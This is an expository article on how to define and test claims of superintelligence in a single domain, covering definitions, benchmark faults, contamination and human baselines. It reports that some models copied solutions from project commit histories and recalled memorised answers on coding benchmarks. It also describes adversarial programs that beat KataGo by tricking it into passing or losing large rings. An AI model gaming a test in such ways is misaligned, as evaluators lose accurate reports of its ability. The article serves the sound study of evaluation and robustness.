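# Defining superintelligence by performance targets in a single domain

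## What a claim of superintelligence in one domain must specify

Superintelligence usually means a mind or machine far more capable than any human at nearly every kind of intellectual work. It can also mean a machine that far outdoes people at one thing, such as chess. The narrower claim is easier to test in chess, because the program can play people and win or lose. Medicine and translation don't produce wins and losses, so anyone who says that a machine is superintelligent at diagnosis has to state what the machine must do, better than whom, by how much and under what conditions.

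### The broad sense and the narrow one

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, trace the idea of superintelligence to I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name and wording. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills, wisdom and creativity in science among these fields. His definition excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they are worse than a single brain at many things (the scientific community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation).

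In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". A domain is a bounded class of problems, such as chess or translation, together with the inputs that count as belonging to it. Bostrom offered the definition as tentative and left open how such an intellect would work and whether it would be conscious. He didn't quantify "greatly". He also replaced the best human brains of the 1998 definition with "humans", so a reader can't tell whether the machine has to beat the average person or the champion. This vagueness does little harm in a book about what might follow from such machines.

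*AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) reports that Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligences, systems that vastly surpass human performance in particular domains and are of no use outside them. The paper's own examples are Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Bostrom observed that bats read sonar better than we do and calculators beat us at arithmetic, but he thought the profound issues arise only when machines have enough general intelligence to replace people across the board.

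### Five grades of performance

Machine performance can be graded more finely than "worse than people" or "far better than people". Yudkowsky (2016), in *Superintelligent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, sorts performance within a domain into five grades. Board games provide an example of each.

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Worse than most humans | Chess programs of the mid-1960s, against tournament players |
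| Par-human | About as good as most humans, better in places and worse in others | Chess on a home computer around 1991, against strong amateurs |
| Weakly superhuman | Better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time | Deep Blue in 1997, on a generous reading of one six-game match |
| Strongly superhuman | Better than all humans by a significant margin | Go programs since 2017 |
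| Optimal | Nothing could do better | Tic-tac-toe; checkers since 2007 |

Four of these grades compare the machine with people, and the result depends on which people. A chess program that loses to most tournament players may still beat most of the population. Ratings of human players also depend on the comparison. The former world champion Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only "with respect to human performance levels", according to a 2026 paper co-written by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and summarised in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*.

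Optimal play is a different standard because it is measured against the best possible play, not against humans. Most people learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly after a little practice, so a computer that does the same is optimal without being superhuman. Yudkowsky allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either strongly superhuman or at least optimal in each cognitive domain. In Go, nobody knows what perfect play looks like, so we can say that the programs are far above the best humans but not how far they are below perfect play.

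In chess, even "better than all humans" can mean either better results over whole games or better judgement in every position. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, clearly meets the first criterion but fails the second. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a forum post, puts the program at about 3700 on the Elo scale, which converts rating gaps into expected results. The human record is Carlsen's 2882. That gap implies odds of about a hundred to one in Stockfish's favour against Carlsen at his peak, though the estimate is rough because engines and people are rated in separate pools. Yet Stockfish misjudges certain "fortress" positions, in which the side with fewer pieces has a defence that the opponent can never break. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish counts the extra pieces and reports a win until its search comes within reach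 of the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without progress.

### Whether narrow systems deserve the word

Erler and Müller call Deep Blue a narrow superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind reserve the term for general systems. They exclude AlphaGo, the company's Go program, and AlphaFold, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in a single domain. Their ASI (artificial superintelligence) has to surpass large groups of human experts across virtually all tasks and domains. They add that a system that only matches human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence as well. They therefore give more weight to breadth than to the level of performance, which is all that counts in the narrow usage.

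Everyone in this dispute agrees on how well AlphaGo plays. They disagree about which facts justify the word "superintelligence", and the answer depends on what one wants to use the word for. The narrow usage suits anyone who wants to know what happens to a field once machines have surpassed people in it. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, treats professional chess as a model case for the effects of superhuman AI on society, and Erler and Müller point out that domain-specific systems alone could threaten many occupations. The broad usage suits the questions Good and Bostrom asked about machines that could replace people at everything, including designing better machines, because a chess program does little to answer those questions.

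The narrow usage also has the awkward consequence that a pocket calculator is a superintelligence at arithmetic. Varoquaux, a researcher who has written about AlphaZero, suggests why we resist this. Computers also memorise numbers far better than we do, but we don't call them superintelligent for it, perhaps because we learn nothing new from them. In 2017, by contrast, the best Go players began to learn previously unknown moves from a program. Requiring that people learn something new is reasonable, but a score doesn't capture this condition, so anyone who wants it has to write it into the criterion.

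The philosopher Susan Schneider uses a separate word, "savant", for systems that far surpass humans in restricted applications but fall far below them elsewhere. The adjectives "narrow" and "general" can also mark this distinction. Narrow superintelligence is performance far above the best humans in one domain, with no claim about any other; general superintelligence, or ASI, is performance far above humans in virtually all cognitive domains. Establishing the narrow claim can mislead an audience that takes it for the general one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against this inference because excellent results on one type of task do not justify assumptions about abilities beyond it.

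### Why a loose definition cannot settle a claim

An operational definition states the measurements used to decide whether a term applies. The best-known example in this field is the imitation game, which Turing proposed in 1950. He thought the question of whether machines can think was too unclear to answer, so he replaced it with a test of whether a machine can pass for a person in a written conversation. Two people who disagree about the nature of thought can still agree on whether a machine passed, but they learn only about what the test measures.

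Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applies this thinking to claims that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind, has already arrived. He finds that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least three choices unstated: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. He argues that a usable definition must be one a system could fail, because otherwise no system can be said to pass it.

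Many popular definitions of AGI require only that the machine outperform people. Aguilera Briones grants that any particular test of this is easy to score, but such a definition doesn't fix the set of tasks, the aggregation rule (how results on different tasks combine into one), or the success condition. The claimant chooses all three, and can do so after seeing the results. For example, he examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if the rule is to count the tasks on which the machine wins and the tasks look broad enough. But the same machines failed under a rule that they must match that adult across a whole battery of human abilities, because the study he relies on found critical deficits in long-term memory storage. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and is of little use for judging the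 systems of late 2026. He also chose and graded the definitions himself, with no second rater. Neither limit affects the logical point that two people can accept every test result and still reach opposite verdicts because they combined the results differently.

Even within a single domain, the result of a comparison can depend on how cases are weighted. Imagine a diagnostic system that is right in 95% of common cases and 40% of rare ones, while doctors are right in 80% and 60%. If there are nine common cases for each rare one, weighting cases by frequency gives the system 89.5% and the doctors 78%. Giving the two kinds equal weight puts the doctors ahead, 70% to 67.5%. A hospital that wants to shorten its queue has reason to prefer the first weighting, while a clinic for patients whom nobody else could diagnose has reason to prefer the second. Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise the same objection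 to attempts to put general intelligence on one scale, because for every plausible set of weights there is another, about as plausible, that gives a very different result. The choice is easier to defend within one domain, but someone still has to make it before the test.

How precise a definition must be depends on its use. Genewein and colleagues ask "on what tasks?" and "compared to which humans?", but set the detailed answers aside because a rough picture is enough to discuss routes from human-level machines to ASI. Aguilera Briones notes that someone who needs an early warning can rationally accept false alarms. A person who has to declare a claim true or false for a regulator or a buyer cannot accept false alarms in the same way.

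### The parts of a criterion

For a single domain, a criterion has to settle five matters before anyone runs the test.

- The domain and its tasks. Usually this means a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The rule has to include the weights.
- The human comparison. The human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. Without it a score of 85% means nothing about superiority.
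- The test conditions: time, information, tools and help, for the people and for the machine. On the machine's side much of this lies in the harness, the software, tools and instructions through which a model takes a test. A model that can search the web and check its own answers may score very differently from the same model without those aids.
- The margin, or how far above the human baseline the system must score. "Superhuman" requires only that it score better than a stated human comparison on a stated measure. "Superintelligent" implies a large gap, and somebody has to put a figure on "large".
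- Any requirement beyond the score, such as a limit on dangerous errors, transfer of skill to new tasks, or a contribution to the system's own improvement. A criterion may have none of these, but it should say so.

Aguilera Briones adds two safeguards for AGI that also apply to a single domain. Revisions to the criterion should apply only to future tests, not to results already known. The public should also know who wrote the criterion, who certifies the result and what each gains from it, so that outsiders can check whether a company that writes its own test has written a fair one.

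The right-hand column below turns the claim that a system is "better than doctors at diagnosis" into a test the system could fail. The figures are invented, and another designer could defend different ones.

| Part | "Better than doctors at diagnosis" | A version that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Domain and tasks | Unstated | 200 consecutive adults who arrive at ten emergency departments without a diagnosis, all after the system's training ended. A panel fixes the correct answer six months later. The score is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis offered is correct, with equal weight for every case. |
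| Human comparison | "Doctors" | Fifty emergency physicians with ten years' practice. Each works alone through all 200 cases, and the best individual score is the baseline. |
| Test conditions | Unstated | Both sides see the patient's record as it stood after one hour. Physicians have twenty minutes a case and may search the medical literature, but may not use AI. The system runs in one fixed version and harness, gives one answer per case and has no human help. |
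| Margin | "Better" | At least ten percentage points above the baseline. |
| Beyond the score | Unstated | The system misses no more life-threatening conditions than the physician who set the baseline. |

Suppose the best physician gets 72% of the cases right. The system then needs 82%, ten points more. At 78% it would be superhuman on this measure, compared with these physicians, but would still fail the criterion. If the physicians can consult a colleague and their best score rises to 80%, the system needs 90%, so a score of 84%, which passed before, now fails. If the cases are so easy that the best physician gets 94%, no system can pass, because it would need 104%. This is one form of a more general problem called saturation, in which scores are so near a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates systems. For general intelligence, Genewein and colleagues regard measuring progress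 above the human level with any finite benchmark as an unsolved problem.

The filled-in claim is much narrower than the slogan. It concerns fifty physicians and 200 patients, and doesn't cover children, skin complaints or patients who leave out the important symptom. This is a reason to choose the cases with care. But going back to the slogan wouldn't solve the problem, because it covers those patients only in the sense that no result from any of them could count against it.

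## Choosing the domain, its tasks and the inputs that count

A domain such as programming is too broad to test directly. A tester first needs a rule for which problems belong to it. The rule must settle which languages count, how long a job may take, and whether repairs to old code count as well as new programs. The tester then needs a supply of problems that satisfy the rule and a way to sample from them. Any of these steps can make the test cover less of programming than the claim does.

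### Drawing the boundary and taking a sample

The supply of problems often sets the boundary of the domain. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem is an issue the project's contributors had already resolved, so it came with a human fix and a set of tests. This is a sensible way to collect problems with known answers, but it excludes jobs without a ready-made answer. A high score therefore supports a claim about repairing established Python libraries, but not about programming in general, which needs other evidence.

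Testing a system on 200 consecutive hospital patients prevents anyone from picking convenient cases. However, a condition that affects one patient in a hundred will appear only about twice, and there is roughly a one in seven chance that it won't appear at all. Designers therefore add rare or difficult cases, which changes what the score means. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, discuss an extreme version, in which people study a model's output and write new items to exploit its weaknesses. They warn that such items can give rare events too much weight and that the collection depends on the model its writers were trying to defeat. The simplest precaution is to report results on the added cases separately from those on the original sample.

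People and machines also have to be tested on the same items. Declerck and colleagues found that on almost all the tasks in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, the systems answered the full test set while people answered a small part of it. For one set of yes/no questions, people answered only 3%. If those questions were harder or easier than the rest, the scores would differ even between people and systems of equal ability.

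### Answers a machine can check and answers people must judge

In some domains a mechanical procedure decides whether an answer is right. The rules of Go determine who won. A proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language, verifies every step of a proof. A test suite runs code and compares the results with the expected ones. The checker can be far less able than whoever produced the answer. For example, a beginner can count the score of a Go game between two programs that no human could beat. This is why superhuman performance is easiest to establish in these domains.

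A mechanical check covers only what somebody wrote into it. A proof assistant confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to decide whether that statement expresses the original question. Even in Go, the scoring rules can produce odd winners. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program that won 99.9% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, when KataGo played without looking ahead. Their program got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game. The computer rules gave KataGo no points for a large area that still contained a few enemy stones, so KataGo lost. The win was valid under those rules, but the winning program was so weak at Go that amateurs could beat it.

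Translation, legal advice and much of medicine offer no such procedure, so people have to judge the answers, and their mistakes limit what a test can measure near the top of the scale. Suppose a panel of physicians writes the answer key for a diagnostic test and gets 6% of the cases wrong. A system that is right every time scores 94%, while one that reproduces the panel's opinions, mistakes included, scores 100%. The key works well for ranking students but not for testing a claim of superintelligence. Real keys contain worse errors than subtle misdiagnoses. Declerck and colleagues found a reading-comprehension item that asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The official answer is "true", although the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

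Judges who work without an answer key face a similar problem, since they may be unable to tell whether an answer they would never have given is an insight or a mistake. They can still sometimes assess answers better than their own. A physician who missed a diagnosis may recognise it as correct when someone else proposes it, because it explains a symptom that nothing else did. Judging is hardest when checking an answer takes the same skill as finding it.

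One remedy is to wait for the outcome. A diagnosis that looked odd at first may prove right months later. But this is slow, and outcomes depend on more than the quality of the answer. The treatment for a mistaken diagnosis may happen to cure the actual disease, and a client can lose a case despite good legal advice. Some work, such as the translation of a poem, has no later outcome that would show how good it is.

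Pairwise comparison needs no waiting. A judge sees two answers, without knowing where they came from, and picks the better one. Two judges who disagree about what deserves 70 out of 100 may still agree on which answer is better. But they still have to be able to tell which is better, and they may prefer an answer because it is longer or more fluent. Pairwise results also may not produce a consistent ranking. In the Go experiments, Wang and colleagues' programs beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but amateurs beat those programs. A system's share of wins therefore depends on which opponents it is compared with.

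A third approach is to work out what would follow if an answer were right and check whether it does. An engineer can run the code, and a reader with no access to the original can try to assemble a cupboard from the translated instructions. In Go, the players can continue the game. When Wang and colleagues' strongest program was beating KataGo, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost a decisive group of stones. KataGo evaluates ordinary positions better than any human, so an expert panel might well have accepted its estimate, but the next few moves showed it was wrong. This method can leave parts of an answer unchecked, since a well-built cupboard shows that the instructions were clear but not that the warranty was translated correctly.

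### When the test items are faulty

Mechanically checked problems can be faulty even in programming, which seems well suited to such checks, and even after unusually careful review. A model working on a SWE-bench problem receives the issue description and the code as it stood before the fix, and its solution must pass every test without the model seeing any of them. Because many of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests, OpenAI asked expert engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers reviewing each. In 2024 it published the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified, but in February 2026 it announced that many of those were faulty too.

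The announcement rests on an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set. OpenAI chose the ones that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a further team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that used another name failed.
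- In 18.8% the tests covered extra work. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, while its tests also checked the repair of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The audit found faults in about 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it covered (59.4%), or 16.4% of the full set of 500. The 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole set, because the audit covered only problems that o3 didn't solve consistently, and unfair tests make models fail. The 16.4% is a minimum, because nobody audited the other 362 problems. Since o3 solved those consistently, few of them can be impossible, but some may have tests that accept wrong solutions.

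OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that advice some months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks based on their instructions, their tests and the models' attempts, and OpenAI then reviewed the flagged tasks twice. One review used AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. The other used five software engineers per task and found 249. OpenAI reports these counts as 27.4% and 34.1% of the whole benchmark and estimates that about 30% of it is broken. The same counts are 70% and 87% of the flagged tasks. The whole-benchmark percentages assume that the filter missed no broken tasks. If 5% of the 445 unflagged tasks were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34%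 to 37%.

A contributor to the forum discussion *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* says they reviewed the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, because OpenAI also counted tasks with tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

Faults like these can make a threshold meaningless. Suppose that 10% of a benchmark's items reject every correct answer. A perfect system scores 90%, so no system can reach a target of 95% by answering correctly, and anyone who doesn't know about the faults will blame the system. The faults also shrink the gaps between scores. If they are spread evenly across the test and the best human can solve 80% of the problems, that person scores 72% against the perfect system's 90%. The real gap of 20 points is measured as 18, so no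 system can meet a required margin of 20 points by answering correctly.

The best reported score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. If 16.4% of the problems were unsolvable, the highest honest score was about 83.6%, so progress may have appeared to slow partly because scores were nearing that limit. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, even though roughly 30% of the tasks were broken. If all of the broken tasks rejected correct answers, no model should have scored much above 70%. Models must therefore have passed some of them, either because the tests were weak or because the models guessed or remembered a requirement that the instructions left out.

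Repairing a benchmark can introduce a new bias. If a system passes 400 of 500 items, and auditors examine only the 100 failures and discard 60 as unfair, the score rises from 80% to 91% (400 of 440). If they also examined the passes, they might find 40 wrong answers that weak tests had accepted, and the score would be 82% (360 of 440). An audit of failures alone can raise a score but never lower it. Auditors should therefore check a random sample of all the items before anyone knows which system the corrections will help.

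### Answers the system has already seen

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers were in the material on which a system trained. OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of each problem. All three models it questioned could reproduce the original human fix or exact wording from the problem description for some problems. In one case Gemini needed only the problem's identification number. The experiment shows that each model had seen part of the test, but not how much this affected its score.

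There is some evidence that earlier exposure to the material helped. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included, from memory, the fact that Django, the software in question, had added this parameter around version 4.1, so the faulty problem had become a test of memory. A score higher than a benchmark's faults should allow is likewise a reason to suspect contamination.

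The usual protection is a held-out test set, whose items developers keep out of training. The organiser can keep the items private or write them after the system's training has ended. Neither method protects a set for long. A developer that runs a private test on its own servers receives the questions. If it tries twenty versions of a system on the set and announces the best result, some of that result is luck. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty items. OpenAI's engineers could examine SWE-bench Pro only because 731 of its tasks were public. An organiser can reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the private items and publishing them once the test is retired.

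OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately and trained reviewers grade as a whole, as in its GDPval benchmark. It admits that this approach takes a lot of resources. The approach also gives up mechanical checking, so the results are again subject to the limits of human judges.

A held-out test set offers no protection if a model can find the answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the rating company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. The remedy is a test harness that removes those records.

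### Typical inputs or all inputs

The discussion so far covers how well a system does on a sample of inputs. A buyer may also want to know whether it fails badly on some inputs, and whether someone could find them on purpose. An average-case criterion measures performance on inputs as they normally occur, while a worst-case criterion measures performance on the most damaging inputs that the rules allow. Go programs meet the average-case criterion, but every version that researchers attacked in the studies below fails the worst-case one.

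After their success with the passing trick, Wang and colleagues altered KataGo so that it could not pass while passing might still affect the result. The trick then failed in all 1,000 games. So they trained a new adversary, a program built only to beat one opponent. It played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving up to the strongest one, which was given more and more search. The adversary could consult KataGo's neural network about any position but could not see the network's weights. Its training used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

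The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo does not detect the danger. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move (visits measure how much a program searches ahead). Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at this setting. More search helped KataGo only a little. At ten million visits per move, which take more than an hour on good consumer hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

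One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits against a network from May 2023. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested later versions of this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a new Go program on a vision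 transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. The table gives the results of newly trained adversaries. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, network of December 2023 | 512 | 91% (a different trick, without a ring) |
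| The same network | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | 65,536 | 27% |
| Training on ring positions, network of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, first adversary | 512 | 81% |
| The same adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, second adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped by making attacks require more compute, and some attacks largely failed when the defender searched further. But a defence that stops a known attack may do little against a new one. During the nine rounds, KataGo usually learned to beat the latest attacker, then lost to the next one, which used a slightly different ring shape. Tseng and colleagues note that these differences hardly matter to a human defender.

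This is a reason for caution about a more encouraging result in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024). They combined the two kinds of network in one program and tested it in 720 games from openings that already contained a ring. It lost 24% of the games, compared with 70% for a similar program of the older design. However, the opponent was the original adversary, and they did not train a new one against their program.

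"Superhuman at Go" still holds as a claim about average-case performance. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a summary of the first attacks, notes that such positions rarely occur in human games. A commenter on the forum post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* estimates that dangerous large rings arise naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games, it would lose at most one game in a thousand this way. A match of 100 ordinary games would have about a 90% chance of containing no such position, so the usual way of testing a Go program would probably miss the weakness. KataGo's training missed it for much the same reason, since the program learned by playing itself and seldom encountered a large ring.

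The claim is false if it includes the worst cases, because a person who knows the method can reliably beat the program. Adam Gleave, who worked on both sets of attacks, says in Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* that his group has started to write "typically superhuman". KataGo's creator, David Wu, calls strong Go programs "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases".

The worst-case comparison may be somewhat unfair to the machine as a test of intelligence. Nobody can freeze a human champion and play millions of games against the copy to find a weakness, and a champion who lost a large ring once would be on guard in the next game. KataGo's network stayed the same throughout each match. Tseng and colleagues suggest programs that adapt while under attack as a possible defence. The unfairness matters less to someone who has to rely on a system that is frozen and that strangers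 can copy and study.

Whether a performance target uses an average should depend on who supplies the inputs. Patients in an emergency department seldom try to fool the diagnostic system, so an average over typical patients, with a separate limit on dangerous errors, may be enough. People committing fraud look for weaknesses in a fraud detector, so its average performance on last year's transactions is a poor predictor of its performance next year.

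Testing a sample of inputs cannot prove that a system has no bad ones, so a worst-case criterion has to state how hard testers must search for them. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring the computation needed to train a successful adversary, and asking separately whether anyone can make the program commit losing blunders that a human would avoid. For Go, a criterion might require that no adversary trained with a tenth of the program's own training computation wins more than 5% of 1,000 games at a stated search setting. The KataGo network of December 2023 would fail this criterion at 512 visits, because an adversary trained with only 6% of the network's training computation won 91% of its games at that setting.

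## Choosing the human comparison

Whether a machine is "better than experts" can depend on which experts it is compared with. *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*, General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection of published human scores, includes three results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. People who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields scored 22%. Experts in the right fields scored 81% in the original study, but experts whom OpenAI recruited later scored 70%. A machine that scored 75% would beat the people from other fields and OpenAI's experts, but not the experts in the original study.

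A tester can compare a system with the average adult, a skilled practitioner, the best individual, a team of experts or an entire field. Each comparison supports a stronger claim than the one before it but is harder to measure, and nobody could carry out the comparison with an entire field.

### From the average adult to the best individual

The average adult is a sensible comparison for things that nearly every adult can do, such as following a conversation. In a specialised domain, it is a very low standard. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering school and professional subjects, crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored 34.5%, while guessing would give 25%. A machine that scored 50% would beat them comfortably but would still be too unreliable to give legal advice.

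Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, set a higher bar by counting only people who have the skill in question. English writing, for example, is measured against adults who are literate and fluent in English. Their scale, "Levels of AGI", has these grades in its version of September 2025, above a level 0 for software without AI:

| Level | Standard | Examples in a single domain |
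|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri and other voice assistants |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The spelling and grammar checker Grammarly |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

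Restricting the comparison to skilled people makes a large difference. If one adult in fifty can read an electrocardiogram, the median person in that group does better than 99% of all adults. But someone still has to decide who has the skill, and it is easy to go back to comparing with everyone. Morris and colleagues put the image generator DALL-E 2 at level 3 because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, which might have put it at a lower level.

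"Levels of AGI" describes its placings as approximate. It puts AlphaFold at level 5 because it predicts protein shapes better than the world's top scientists. It puts AlphaGo at level 4, although Genewein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on "Levels of AGI", call AlphaGo superhuman. Stockfish belongs at level 5 for its results over whole games, but not for its judgement of every position. Level 5 also doesn't require a system to beat humans by any particular margin, so in a single domain it corresponds to "superhuman" and not to "superintelligent".

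To show that a system is better than all humans, a tester has to find the best human. In chess, the tester can use the ratings players have earned in games against each other. Most professions have no champion, so the tester uses the best person in a sample. If the sample is fifty people drawn at random from a million practitioners, about 20,000 practitioners are likely to be better than the best person in the sample.

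Contests offer a partial solution because they have already identified talented people. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) takes its human scores from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Its two reference points are the average score of all contestants and that of the gold medallists, who are roughly the top twelfth. But the medallists are only the best of those young enough to enter, and professional programmers might do better or worse on the same problems.

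### Teams and whole fields

A baseline that takes the best human result on each task may be higher than any one person's score. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in experimental research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the baseline. Suppose one expert scores 9 and 4 on two tasks while another scores 5 and 8. Each averages 6.5, but the best attempts average 8.5, which the two could achieve as a team only if they always knew whose attempt to use.

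A team's score also depends on how the tester combines its members' answers. Imagine five people who each get 80% of a set of yes/no questions right and make their mistakes independently. Averaging their scores gives 80%, while taking a majority vote on each question gives 94%. If one correct answer among the five is enough, the team scores 99.97%. Real people tend to miss the same hard questions, so the gains are smaller in practice. A published human score of 35% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, uses the most generous rule, counting a problem as solved if any team solved it. About 40 exceptional undergraduates and subject experts took part, working in teams for four and a half hours with internet access.

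A team may not be a harder comparison than the best individual. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put groups of people on the same scale as AI models, using technical and scientific benchmarks. It placed single experts at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and "top performers" at 4.53. However, the top performers' figure rests on two scores, one from a leading player of a location-guessing game and one from a three-time gold medallist at the mathematics olympiad. One of the committee scores is the rate at which finance experts agreed with each other rather than a test result.

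The groups had also taken different tests. When the Lab added benchmarks of common sense, average people scored higher than the experts, because the average people had mostly taken tests that people find easy and machines find hard. Whether teams outperform individuals probably depends on the task. A team can divide up a long research problem, but it has less to gain in a timed chess game.

Genewein and colleagues avoid this difficulty by defining a collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from all of humanity could achieve, whether through one outstanding member or a team of the ideal size. To count as ASI, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of experts working together on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. Such a group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation,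 and 20,000 people would put in 200,000 years of expert work. The system should also finish at least ten times faster, in a year or less.

The date is fixed because better textbooks, instruments and software make people more capable over time. People with unlimited access to new technology could even build an ASI and have it solve the problem, so no system could ever surpass them. Genewein and colleagues consider the technology of 2010 insufficient for building an ASI.

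A claim about one domain may need a date other than 2010. By then, chess programs had been beating world champions for years, so experts with 2010 technology could use one, and the test would compare a new chess program with an old one. A tester who wants to compare the new program with people has to choose an earlier date or forbid the experts from using chess programs.

Nobody can hire 20,000 experts for ten years to check a benchmark, so the closest available test is a problem that a field has already failed to solve, such as a mathematical question that specialists have worked on for decades. A system that answers it in a week has done something the field did not do. But far fewer than 20,000 people have worked on most open problems, and a few more months of human effort might have been enough to solve them.

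Genewein and colleagues also consider an alternative "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if it performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They regard this as a higher bar, possibly much higher, because people might still improve the results of systems that already far surpass them. They set it aside because it invites the misunderstanding that people would be obsolete. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would still be needed to direct it towards results they find worthwhile.

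This second test has a practical advantage in a single domain, because one can run the system with and without a few experts and compare the scores. It would probably expose KataGo's weakness, since a person who knew about the large rings could intervene in time. But a system can pass without being better than people, as a perfect tic-tac-toe program would. It can also pass despite making mistakes if the experts accept whatever it proposes.

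*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, includes a small comparison of this kind. Two people attempted each task and were allowed to use a programming assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the competing agent. Neither side was consistently ahead, but the agent scored below the better human attempt on most tasks, which suggests that people still added something. The evidence is weak because the agent's score was an average of three attempts, while the human score was the better of two.

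### How people lost to machines on SuperGLUE

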